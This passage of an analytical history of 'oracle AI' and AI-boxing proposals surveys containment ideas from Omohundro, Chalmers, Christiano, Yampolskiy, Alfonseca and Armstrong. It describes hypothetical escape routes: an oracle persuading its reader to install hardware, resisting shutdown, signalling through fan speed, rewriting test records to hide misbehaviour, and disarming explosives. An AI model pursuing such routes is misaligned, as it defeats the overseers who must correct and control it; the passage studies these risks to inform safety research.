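The oracle must also be able to act, which in this example it does through the reader. If she cannot install hardware, the oracle cannot achieve the scores in the second column, whatever it tells her. And it must represent its hardware as something that might change. If it always assumes that it will keep the same processors, it never compares the two columns, however well it reasons about tumours.

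Omohundro notes that a chess robot built to maximize its stored count of wins could increase the count without playing. An oracle whose utility is a number in its memory might likewise write in a higher number than it could earn by answering questions, however much hardware it had. To avoid this, its builders have to define utility by whether its answers are correct, which gives the oracle a goal about the world.

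The same calculation gives the oracle a reason to protect itself, because being switched off halfway through its 100 questions would reduce its expected number of correct answers by 40. Omohundro (2016) makes the same argument about a chess-playing AI in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out a general version of the reasoning. They divide the world into regions, each in some state, and give the agent a utility function that adds up the value of the regions' final states. The actions the agent can take in each region depend on the resources it puts there. The agent picks the feasible strategy with the best final result.

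Extra resources never reduce this agent's options. So if it can collect some from a region it does not care about, without any permanent loss, it does so unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. It trades with others only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. The theorems describe what such an agent would do but do not establish whether a question-answerer must be one.

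On LessWrong, the argument extends to the disaster that Bostrom wanted builders to rule out, in which the oracle converts all the matter around it into computing hardware. This outcome requires much stronger assumptions than the table does. The oracle must have a way to seize the matter, and its goal must set no limit on how much effort an answer is worth.

### A forecaster that halts

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness* that a safe oracle could be far more passive than the one Yudkowsky was attacking. His machine would take in data, update a huge probability distribution and halt. People could then examine the distribution to find, for example, how likely one event is given another. He compared it to a very fancy version of gzip, a file-compression program, since anything that predicts data well can also compress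 it.

A commenter called Vladimir replied that having accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and leads to the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Legg could not see why it would, since the program runs its update and stops, and does not "want" to compute more accurately. Legg seems to be right on this point. The oracle in the table seeks hardware because it compares two futures and chooses between them, but a program can improve a probability distribution without doing either.

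Vladimir later made a more careful guess, that the dangerous systems might be those that model their own hardware and the outside world as parts of the same computation, so that using outside matter looks like another way to continue the job. Legg found this plausible, and it worried him because the difference between dangerous and safe systems might be very small.

Yudkowsky worried instead that, to predict a complicated world, the forecaster would have to find and run programs that imitate parts of it. If someone asked what a typical Unfriendly AI would do, the forecaster's model might contain a running Unfriendly AI. A search for better compression programs might also turn up a self-improving AI. Legg accepted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem and proposed a fixed statistical method instead. Yudkowsky asked whether this method could infer Newton's laws, and Legg guessed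 that the plain form could not. He still thought such a machine could be useful, and mentioned the investor Jim Simons, who had made $3 billion the previous year from a company that used computers to find statistical patterns in markets.

So Legg defended a forecaster that need not plan, at the price of making it weaker than what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle. Nobody in the exchange showed where between a market forecaster and a superhuman scientist planning becomes unavoidable. (A related dispute concerns predictors that developers train on data. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor may be one that plans, because planning is so general a method.)

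### Searching for an answer and wanting an outcome

A machine could also plan a great deal without wanting any of its plans to happen. Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, defends a later version of Yudkowsky's argument. He uses "want" only to describe behaviour. A system wants something if it keeps steering towards it, whatever obstacles turn up. The world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long project in advance for every surprise, so he expects a machine that succeeds at long projects to want things in this sense.

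Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that a system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If asked about Y, it would do the same for Y. It could also handle surprises, since its users can ask again whenever something changes. Christiano thought that the argument for danger switched between two meanings of "want". In one of them, users can change what the system wants by typing a different request, so its owners have little reason to fear that it will undermine their tests.

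Another participant said that he could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The reply was that he still wanted something, if only to make his point, and that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably also have goals, with answering questions unlikely to be the main one. That may be true, but it is a different argument from the one in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Yudkowsky began with a machine whose goal was to answer questions and worried about its subgoals. The reply implies that the boxed AI would be an agent with some unrelated goal its builders did not choose, which requires separate evidence about how developers would end up building such an AI.

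Humans are a difficult case for Yudkowsky's third premise. They find rare and hard answers without being pure consequentialists, who would judge every act only by its results. A biologist would get more done if she stole her neighbour's computers, but she usually doesn't, and not always because she has calculated the risk of arrest. People also have many wants that come and go without their trying to preserve them. One commenter on Soares's essay compares these wants to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and quietly closes when they are not.

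Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove such lapses from itself because an inconsistent agent wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. An agent that removes every inconsistency of this kind will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. But a biologist who consistently refuses to steal doesn't have circular preferences. Another commenter on Soares's essay notes that some utility function fits any sequence of behaviour, including the biologist's, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a consistent agent will grab computers.

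Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* suggests that people who seem unambitious mostly lack easy opportunities. Many of them eagerly pile up resources in a board game, and few have ever had the chance to make a billion dollars with little effort. A superintelligence would have far more such chances. Human restraint does show that a capable agent need not be ruthless, but it is weak evidence that a much more powerful machine would show the same restraint.

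### "No effects except through answers"

Yudkowsky describes a proposal that people often fell back on at this stage in the discussion. The builders would give the AI the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, and assign infinite negative utility to any other effect.

Physics rules this out because computing moves electrons through transistors and may spin a hard drive, whose gravity shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron. Yudkowsky adds that such disturbances may grow, since in a chaotic system like the weather a tiny push can eventually change a hurricane's path.

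Even if an action had only a small chance of breaking the rule, the infinite penalty would swamp everything else. If *u* is the value of the answer and ε is the probability of a forbidden effect, then for any ε above zero:

EU = (1 − ε) × u + ε × (−∞) = −∞

A correct answer, a wrong answer and an attempt to seize the building all score minus infinity. So does sitting idle, because an idle computer still draws current. Since every option scores the same, the rule gives the oracle no guidance. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that moral philosophers use the same device when they restate an absolute ban on lying as infinite disvalue that each person attaches to her own lies. An agent who is never quite certain that she is telling the truth has the same problem.

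A large finite penalty avoids the infinities. Let it be 1,000,000, with a correct answer worth 1, and return to the oracle with expected accuracies of 0.80 and 0.95. This time it could get the hardware by breaking into another computer before it answers. If "effect" still means any physical effect whatever, every action is certain to incur the penalty:

- Answer now: 0.80 − 1,000,000
- Break in first: 0.95 − 1,000,000

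The penalty is the same on both lines, so it cancels out, and the oracle breaks in as it would have without a penalty.

To make the penalty matter, the builders have to say which effects are big enough to count. Suppose they manage this, and that answering now has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such an effect, while breaking in has a one-in-two chance:

- Answer now: 0.80 − 0.001 = 0.799
- Break in first: 0.95 − 500,000 = −499,999.05

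Now the oracle answers, but the penalty also makes it very cautious. If silence carried no risk and were worth 0, the oracle would stay silent whenever answering had more than an 8-in-10-million chance of causing a forbidden effect. Lowering the penalty would make it answer more often and accept greater risks.

Exempting answers from the penalty causes more trouble than the arithmetic. An oracle that persuades its reader to install new processors incurs no penalty, because it has affected the world only through its answers. The builders meant to exempt only the effects they intended, but Yudkowsky points out that "the way the programmers meant them" is not a category in physics that the machine could pick up. They could require the reader's consent, but the oracle might trick her into giving it. Informed consent would require the machine to know what she cares about, as with the side effects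 of the tumour treatment.

### Which oracles are FAI-complete

Computer scientists call a task "AI-complete" if it requires solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. By analogy, Yudkowsky called some oracles "FAI-complete", meaning that nobody could build them safely without solving the whole problem of Friendly AI. His example is an oracle that can correctly answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Such an oracle must already contain a working account of what is right. Yudkowsky asked why builders who could supply that account wouldn't have the AI act on it directly.

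A partial answer is that a machine could know what people value without being motivated by it. It might report human values accurately, as it would report the melting point of lead, even if accuracy was its only goal. People could then study the report before anyone acted on it. But they would need a way to tell a correct account from a subtly wrong one, and Yudkowsky's argument about rare targets suggests that most accounts would be wrong.

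He also had a reason that applies to factual questions. In the comments, a critic imagined two rooms that answer questions about proteins, one containing an oracle and the other a team of scientists. He argued that if the answers are the same, the oracle's room is no more dangerous than the scientists'. Another commenter replied that scientists who noticed that a protein could destroy the world might decide not to develop it, while an oracle with no such concern would provide it. The critic thought users could learn to be careful, as they already are with search engines. That works when a careful user could spot the danger.

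Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that a self-improving oracle's goal has to stay intact through every rewrite of its code. If the oracle rewrites itself a billion times, keeping the total risk of corruption at 1 per cent means that each rewrite can carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. This is a serious problem for a machine that reaches superintelligence by rewriting itself, but it does not arise for one that cannot alter its own code.

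Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle," but he said that making one behave as its builders imagine is a large Friendly AI problem in its own right. In the comments, he described the best version as a "Friendly Oracle AI", whose builders skip none of the hard work. It checks the distant effects of its answers and can refuse to give them.

A reader had asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile precaution, or would merely add "another two bits of safety" to the 50 the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, two bits would cut it to a quarter. Yudkowsky replied that Bostrom thought the oracle concept might be important, and that Bostrom was one of the few people in Yudkowsky's field he did not disagree with lightly. So every year or so, Yudkowsky reconsidered how much safety an oracle would add.

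Other readers suspected that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were picturing different machines. Legg suggested that Bostrom might have something much more limited in mind. Another reader asked how hard Yudkowsky had tried to get a complete description from Bostrom, and whether the oracle would accept questions in English or only in a language as precise as computer code. Another commenter said Bostrom had a practical reason to be interested, since a mistake that would be catastrophic in an AI acting freely might be survivable in a Friendly oracle, which could then point out the mistake in the plans for its successor.

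### Safe but useless

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were stating the link between ability and goals more cautiously. *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the online material for their book, claims that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to" make them want things, in Soares's behavioural sense. Their main argument against boxes no longer depends on that link, or on the AI's ability to persuade someone to let it out.

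*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* concedes that people could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because its builders want new medicines and technologies from it. Once they ask for those, they face Wilson's objection that an oracle can reshape the world through the person who asks. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, the only person allowed to talk to the AI. To build what it designs, she has to follow many instructions that she does not fully understand, and at that point, they write, she is the AI's arms and legs. They also regard the discussion as rather quaint, now that AI companies connect their models to the internet.

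The argument works well for an invention that Alice cannot check. But their further claim, that people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world, is too broad, because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If Alice asks for the factors of a 500-digit number, she can multiply them on another computer to see whether they are right, whatever the AI was trying to achieve.

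## 2010 to 2021: attempts to define a box that does not leak

Earlier proposals to box an AI usually described the box in a sentence or two, as sealed hardware or a computer without a network connection. From about 2009, philosophers and computer scientists tried to work out exactly what a secure box would have to do and whether anyone could build one.

### Chalmers's simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof singularity" in a talk in October 2009 and published a fuller version in 2010. "Singularity" here means the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems start to design better AI systems. He suggested developing advanced AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without acting directly on ours. Its makers would watch how it behaved before deciding whether to give it any access to the real world. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post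 about the talk, lists four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. The second rule refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which taking a red pill lets a person leave the simulation.

Even if the simulation contains no red pill, its makers can let the AI out by connecting it to the internet or building it a body. An AI that knew about them could tell them how many lives it would save if they did. Even without talking to them, an AI that knew they were watching and understood what impressed them could behave in whatever way would make them want to release it.

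To do that, the AI would need to know something about people, and it could learn a great deal about human psychology from human texts. Chalmers therefore concluded that the makers must stop information from leaking in as well as out. They could not stop all of it, because the design of the simulated world is itself evidence about its designers. He imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the AIs, which would search their world for flaws that revealed its creators' weaknesses.

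Chalmers called a truly leakproof singularity "impossible, or at least pointless". Information leaves the simulated world as soon as anyone looks at it, and if its makers never looked, they could not find out whether the AI was safe, let alone get a cancer drug from it. An oracle breaks his rules against information entering or leaving, since the researcher's question and patient records go in and ten pages come out. His simulated world is better understood as a place to observe an AI before anyone uses it. He briefly considered an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step, but expected that people would eventually build autonomous AIs anyway.

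Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would almost certainly manage it. This is plausible if the AI can talk to its makers or has read human writing, as every current language model has, but less convincing if it has seen only a simple artificial world. Such an AI might notice that its world rounds distances to 15 decimal places and infer that it is running on a digital computer, but it would learn almost nothing from this about what would persuade a particular researcher to let it out.

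Chalmers was more hopeful about confining early systems that were not yet far beyond human intelligence. The makers could run the AI's mind and the physics of its simulated world as separate programs, as computer games often do. An AI that examined its simulated body would find no brain in it, and Chalmers expected it to conclude that mind and matter are separate substances. It would also have trouble improving its own code, so researchers could study it without worrying about runaway self-improvement. If they disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to recommend switching it off, because he thought that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

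### Computing on encrypted data

A simulated world still runs on a real computer, which gives off heat and radio waves that might carry information. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed running the AI in encrypted form to make these emissions harmless, rather than trying to block them.

Normally, people have to decrypt data before they can do anything useful with it. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives the example of someone who encrypts a number with an ordinary cipher, doubles the encrypted version, decrypts the result and gets gibberish. In a homomorphic scheme, calculations on the encrypted numbers have predictable effects on the numbers they hide.

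A toy version encrypts each number by multiplying it by a secret key, 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. Somebody without the key can add these to get 56, and the owner of the key divides by 7 to get 8, the correct sum. The scheme fails for multiplication, because 21 times 35 is 735, which decrypts to 105 instead of 15. Anyone could also break this cipher. A computer can carry out any calculation by combining additions and multiplications, so a scheme that handles both can run any program. Nobody knew whether a secure one could exist until the computer scientist Craig Gentry found one in 2009. Its security depends on the assumption that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is too hard for computers to solve.

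With such a scheme, the owners can encrypt an AI and all its data, then run it without ever decrypting it. Christiano's argument that this would stop leaks is short:

1. Suppose that running the encrypted AI had some effect on the outside world that a computer could detect, such as a pattern in the heat from the processor.
2. Running an encrypted harmless program of the same length would not have that effect.
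3. Someone without the key could therefore tell the two encrypted programs apart by looking for the effect.
4. That would break the encryption, since a secure scheme makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted messages apart without the key.

As long as the encryption holds, the AI cannot send signals through the heat, timing or anything else about the computation. This is a big advance on Lampson's approach, which required the builders to think of each channel before they could block it.

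The guarantee ends when somebody decrypts an answer. In Christiano's main example, the owners of an unfriendly AI called Hal ask it for a new version of itself that is provably friendly. An automatic checker, also running in encrypted form, tests the result. The owners destroy Hal and decrypt a single bit that indicates whether the new AI passed. If it did, they run it, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

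This depends on a test for friendliness that a hostile superintelligence cannot fool. One commenter, who was working on proofs of friendliness, thought it very unlikely that people would have such a test before they could simply build a Friendly AI themselves. The commenter's own methods were meant to preserve good intentions that programmers had put in at the start, and would not work on a finished AI from an enemy. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, although he admitted that even stating formally what friendliness means is incredibly difficult. He added a note to the post saying that the friendliness test was not its main point. He was proposing a general way to quarantine dangerous code and pass all its output through an automatic filter.

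How well a filter works depends on the question. If Hal has to find the prime factors of a large number, there is only one right answer, and Hal can only choose whether to give it. If the owners ask for a drug and the filter would accept any of a million molecules, Hal can choose among them. That choice carries only about 20 bits of information, but Hal could use it to pick a molecule with a harmful property that the filter does not test for. An essay or a plan gives Hal far more freedom, and nobody knows how to write a filter that recognises a manipulative essay.

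Commenters considered a particularly risky kind of answer, a textbook that would teach humans to build Friendly AI. One suggestion was that each group of researchers should write a new textbook for the next group, in the hope that any manipulation in the original would be lost in the rewriting. Christiano thought that a book that could take over its reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally destructive book.

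The owners also have to protect the secret key. Christiano warned that calculations with the key give off radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might use this to reconstruct the key if the owners gave the AI detailed sensor data. The method also requires much more computing. He called the known schemes "very inefficient", and one optimistic guess in the comments was that better ones might make a program ten times slower on twenty times as many processors. That would still be 200 times the computing for the same result, which would be hard for a company with competitors to accept.

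The idea still has supporters. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, describes one person's project to build "the safest cryptographic box in the world". In a later discussion of how much to decrypt, the author thought even 256 bits would be too much if people outside examined them thoroughly. That is about 32 characters, roughly one-thousandth of Bostrom's ten-page print-out.

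### Boxes that only have to last for a while

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to formalise the problem that Chalmers had raised. He extended Lampson's confinement problem to machines that might be superintelligent and called the result the AI confinement problem. He reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for a more secure box, which he hoped might delay the harmful effects of superintelligence while people benefited from its answers.

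*The AI containment problem*, a later article by Yampolskiy for the Institute of Art and Ideas, describes a covert channel that a designer might easily miss. An AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could send messages in Morse code by varying the fan's speed.

However, a covert channel needs a receiver. In Lampson's payroll example, the receiver was the program's owner, who was outside, knew the code and was waiting for the salaries. A newly built oracle has no such receiver. A technician who noticed Morse code coming from the fan would probably be alarmed rather than persuaded. Such a channel is more worrying if another AI is listening, or if the oracle has already won someone over through its ordinary answers.

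Yampolskiy thought that secure long-term confinement was unlikely, and hoped only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In 2016 he, James Babcock and János Kramár considered a box for the more limited purpose of testing an AI that might be dangerous. Developers need to test an AI to find out whether it is safe, but during testing it might copy itself onto the internet, persuade the developers to do something dangerous, or tamper with the test environment.

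They asked how to build a container in which tests would be both safe and reliable, even if nobody knew what the AI wanted or how capable it was. Reliability is easy to overlook, because an AI can defeat a test without ever leaving the box. Suppose that it misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 trials and that the results are on a disk it can write to. It could change the 40 to zero, and the developers would then release it themselves. So the container has to protect the test records from the AI as well as the outside world. (The same three researchers followed this with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* the next year.)

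Confining an AI temporarily for testing is a more realistic aim than confining it permanently. The container only has to hold early systems long enough for people to learn what they are like, and Chalmers thought there was some hope of confining those systems.

### A proof that no test can detect every harmful program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. Their argument is based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

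Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program never will. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would loop forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it could not work for every program.

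In the paper, a superintelligent machine is a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm test, which looks at any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people. The proof that there can be no such test goes as follows:

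1. Assume that a harm test exists and works for every program.
2. Choose any program T, and suppose that you want to know whether it halts.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
4. Running T harms nobody, because it is only a calculation inside a computer. The new program is therefore harmful if T halts and harmless if T runs forever.
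5. Apply the harm test to the new program. The result tells you whether T halts.
6. The harm test would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such test.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

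The proof is valid, but it has little to do with harm or superintelligence. The same argument works if the harmful action in the third step is changed to printing the word "hello". It then shows that no general test can determine whether a program will ever print "hello", although programmers still write programs that they know will print it.

### What the proof leaves possible

The proof's main limitation is that it rules out only a single procedure that works for every possible program. It does not show that any particular AI is impossible to check.

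Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers" in their paper to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. A busy beaver is the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no general procedure can identify them all. In 2016 the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. People believed that about 40 others would never halt but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine could beat the record, which solved the problem for every machine of that size even though it remains unsolvable in general.

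The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control strategy has to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A strategy that refuses to run anything blocks every harmful program. A more useful strategy would run only programs that come with a proof of safety that a computer can check. It would reject some safe programs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues that any finite set of rules must do so. This is a real drawback, but an owner who wants one safe oracle does not need to approve every possible safe oracle.

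Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that computer scientists can already prove some programs correct, such as those that schedule trains, but only for very restricted kinds of program and input. They think such methods cannot help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to tackle epidemics, poverty or climate change needs the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect that checking such a machine would be extremely difficult, but the theorem does not prove it. People also use phone apps every day that nobody can prove harmless, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede that computability theory cannot show whether a superintelligence would be safe in practice.

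The theorem matters more if the program is trying to defeat the test. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents, meaning language models that can have a computer run programs for them. For any algorithm that sorts agents into safe and unsafe, they construct an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. No sensible developer would build such an agent by accident, but a hostile AI with a copy of the test could act like one. The AI's owners can reduce this risk by keeping the test secret or by requiring a proof of safety, since there is no valid proof that an unsafe agent is safe.

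Unlike Turing's imaginary machines, real computers have finite memory, and so only finitely many possible states. A computer that keeps running must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. This may not help much in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson show that limiting an agent's memory and running time makes a general safety test possible, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. Every known general method for solving such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

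A short time limit makes some questions easy to answer. To find out what Bostrom's oracle will print within five seconds, its owners can run it for five seconds on an isolated machine. They still have to work out whether the answer is safe to use, but for a drug, that is a question about biology rather than about whether programs halt.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that if a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no procedure can certify that it will stay safe unless it eventually stops changing its behaviour. Owners can avoid this problem by not letting an oracle alter its own code.

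The most detailed published criticism concerns another part of the paper, where Alfonseca and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem extends Turing's result to every question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, except those with the same answer for all programs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that the theorem does not cover questions about how a program reaches its output. Two programs might always print the same answer, although one of them writes down a secret while working and then erases it. Anyone watching its memory could read the secret, so only the other program is properly contained. Fox concludes that if containment requires preventing leaks of this kind, Rice's theorem cannot show that containment is undecidable.

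Fox makes the same objection to the paper's claim that people might be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Intelligence probably depends on speed as well as output, since few people would have been impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question.

The objection is correct about Rice's theorem, but it does not affect the six-step proof, which never uses that theorem. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a program's output, as it does in the paper. Adding a ban on leaks to the definition probably does not make containment decidable. A program could run another program, T, harmlessly and leak a secret only if T finishes, so a general test for leaks would solve the halting problem. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable on the stricter definition, partly because of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, but those are evidence about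 whether people can resist persuasion, not about whether an algorithm can decide containment.

The theorem does not apply to a physical box, such as a locked room with no network connection, because the box blocks harmful and harmless actions alike and so does not have to predict harm. The proof itself relies on a box of this kind. In the fourth step, running T is harmless because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world".

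An oracle's answers have to leave the room, so someone has to decide whether each one is safe to read and act on. That may be very hard, but it is a much smaller task than the one in the theorem, because the reader has to judge only the ten pages in front of her rather than everything that every possible program might do.

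## 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine the ways to control an oracle

Confining an oracle can be worthwhile even if the confinement is imperfect. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom review the precautions an oracle's owners could take and consider how much each would help. The precautions fall into three groups: capability control, motivational control, and checks meant to catch an oracle that has begun to misbehave. Armstrong covers the same methods more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

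### The machine and its job

The three authors imagine an AI running on a single physical device that its users can reset. The AI also has a large read-only library, such as a local copy of Wikipedia, which a reset leaves untouched. Users can therefore erase what the AI has worked out about them and still leave it with reference material on subjects such as chemistry. The authors usually assume that the AI maximizes a utility function, though they allow for other designs.

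The oracle is meant to answer questions accurately, but even that goal is hard to define. Suppose the cancer researcher asks why the tumour stopped responding to the drug. "Because its cells changed" would be accurate but useless, as would a list of every molecule in the tumour, which she could never finish reading. Armstrong conceded the difficulty in the discussion below his blog post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* and restated the goal as "informatively mostly accurate".

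The builders could make this precise by scoring each answer on the probability the researcher gives to the true explanation after reading it, but that would reward manipulation. If an honest account of the evidence would leave her 70 per cent confident in that explanation and an invented experiment would leave her 95 per cent confident, the oracle scores higher by inventing the experiment. The builders could instead score the text for accuracy, but they would then need another way to tell the oracle which facts are worth mentioning.

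### Walls

Capability control starts with physical confinement. The companion paper suggests putting the AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, filled with inert gas or kept under vacuum and perhaps buried in a concrete bunker. The AI should have no limbs and little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot start manufacturing things. The owners could also pack explosives around the cage and give a guard the trigger. Armstrong trusts crude precautions more than clever ones, because an AI might use a blinking light to hack an advanced lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

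Armstrong thinks a well-designed box of this kind would stop every escape except those that go through people. The AI could still persuade someone to release it, as Yudkowsky did when he played the AI in the AI-box experiments. It could also design a useful technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, or become indispensable. A country whose hospitals and power stations all depend on an oracle's advice may not dare to switch it off, whatever it does. Armstrong concludes that owners should always use physical barriers but never rely on them alone.

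### Short answers

The owners can also hold the oracle to the replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, so 100 replies carry at most

100 × 1.58 = 158 bits

which is roughly 20 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for a password but not for much of an argument.

This is an upper limit, and the owners can often get below it. If they can check 90 of the 100 answers, a cautious oracle will answer those truthfully and can use only the other ten to send a message of its own. Ten replies carry less than 16 bits. Longer answers use up the allowance quickly. A probability given to three significant figures carries about 10 bits, as much as six of the three-way replies. Armstrong points out that a more detailed answer may partly make up for this by saving follow-up questions.

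The number of bits in a message measures its length, not its importance. For example, a false "yes" to "Is this virus safe to release?" carries less than two bits. Armstrong grants that short answers would not stop an oracle from pushing human development in a direction it preferred, but they would make persuasion much slower, and he still considers them very useful.

### Resets and virtual worlds

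He ranks three other limits on information next, the first of which is resetting the oracle after each run. Resetting works less well if the researcher enters earlier answers along with a new question, because the oracle could use those answers to leave notes for itself. An oracle could also mislead consistently without any memory, since the same program with the same library and goals will tend to slant its answers the same way each time.

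The next method is to create fake levels of reality by running the AI on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine. An AI that breaks out of one enters the next, and may reveal its intentions before it reaches a real computer. Armstrong thinks this is useful for a highly technical machine that answers highly technical questions. *Thinking inside the box* warns more firmly against naively relying on a virtual world. The danger comes from the library the AI is assumed to have, since a machine that has read Wikipedia knows that people use virtual machines to contain suspicious programs.

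Limiting the oracle's input comes last, because a superintelligence could learn so much from whatever remained.

### Rules

Armstrong sees the most room for progress in motivational control. He expects little from more research on barriers to confine an oracle, since people already have a fair idea of how to build them.

The most obvious approach is to give the AI rules, such as "stay in the box". To enforce that rule, a programmer has to define the AI, the box and "staying in". The definition of the AI must cover exact copies, slightly altered copies, different programs that behave the same way and groups of small programs that together do the same job. The box is easier to define, but "staying in" is harder, because the definition must allow the computer's waste heat to leave the room but not the beam of a laser that the AI builds to attack the outside world.

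Rules that refer to time have a similar problem. Armstrong imagines an AI whose rules allow it to kill someone painlessly, for some other benefit, if that person would die a microsecond later anyway. If the AI redefined a microsecond as a thousand years, this seemingly harmless rule would apply to everyone. A new theory of physics could also undermine the rules. If they refer to electrons and the AI concludes that electrons don't exist, the rules no longer restrict anything.

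Armstrong thought rules might be the most secure method if someone could define their terms properly, and he hoped a few good ideas would be enough to define space and time. Even perfect definitions would only cover the dangers the programmers had thought of.

### Training by reward

Training an AI avoids the need to define concepts for it. People reward the behaviour they want, and the AI learns concepts that nobody could have spelled out. It might learn about time from the ticking of a clock. Concepts learned this way should survive a change in physics better than a written definition would, and an AI that had learned the right ones would follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter.

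Armstrong sees two dangers in training an oracle, besides the difficulty of checking what it has learned. First, a concept may change its meaning when training ends and the AI takes on a new role. For example, an oracle that learned "do not mislead the trainer" might not apply the rule to a user. Second, training gives the AI practice in manipulation. Its rewards come from people, so it learns which replies please them and builds an increasingly detailed model of how they react.

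### A short-sighted oracle

If the oracle does have an explicit utility function, its builders can make it care less about the future. Economists call this discounting. Take the earlier oracle that answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent with better hardware, and can get that hardware by spending one answer on persuading its reader. Suppose now that it expects to go on answering forever but values each correct answer at only *d* times the one before. Persuasion costs it 0.80 at once and gains it 0.15 on every later question, so it is worthwhile only if

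0.15 × (d + d² + d³ + …) > 0.80

This holds when *d* is greater than about 0.84. An oracle that values each answer at 80 per cent of the one before will therefore just answer the question, even with an endless series of questions ahead of it.

Discounting the future is easy to implement and would remove many of an oracle's reasons to scheme. But it works only against plans that take a long time to succeed, so it wouldn't stop an oracle that can gain control of something within a single answer. The builders must also prevent the oracle from tampering with the clock, which again raises the problem of defining time. A short-sighted oracle would also have no reason to avoid an answer that causes a disaster in ten years.

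### Making an AI indifferent to explosives

A clever AI that intends to escape will first disarm the guard's explosives or deceive the guard. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed changing the utility function so that the AI doesn't care whether the explosives go off.

The method needs a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. When the guard presses the button, the device makes the measurement. If X = 1, which is almost certain, the explosives detonate. If X = 0, nothing happens. Let *u* be the AI's original utility function. For any history of the world up to the moment of measurement, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds that continue with an explosion, and U(E₀) the average utility of those that continue without one. The new utility function *v* gives each world ω this value:

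- v(ω) = u(ω), if X = 0 or nobody makes the measurement
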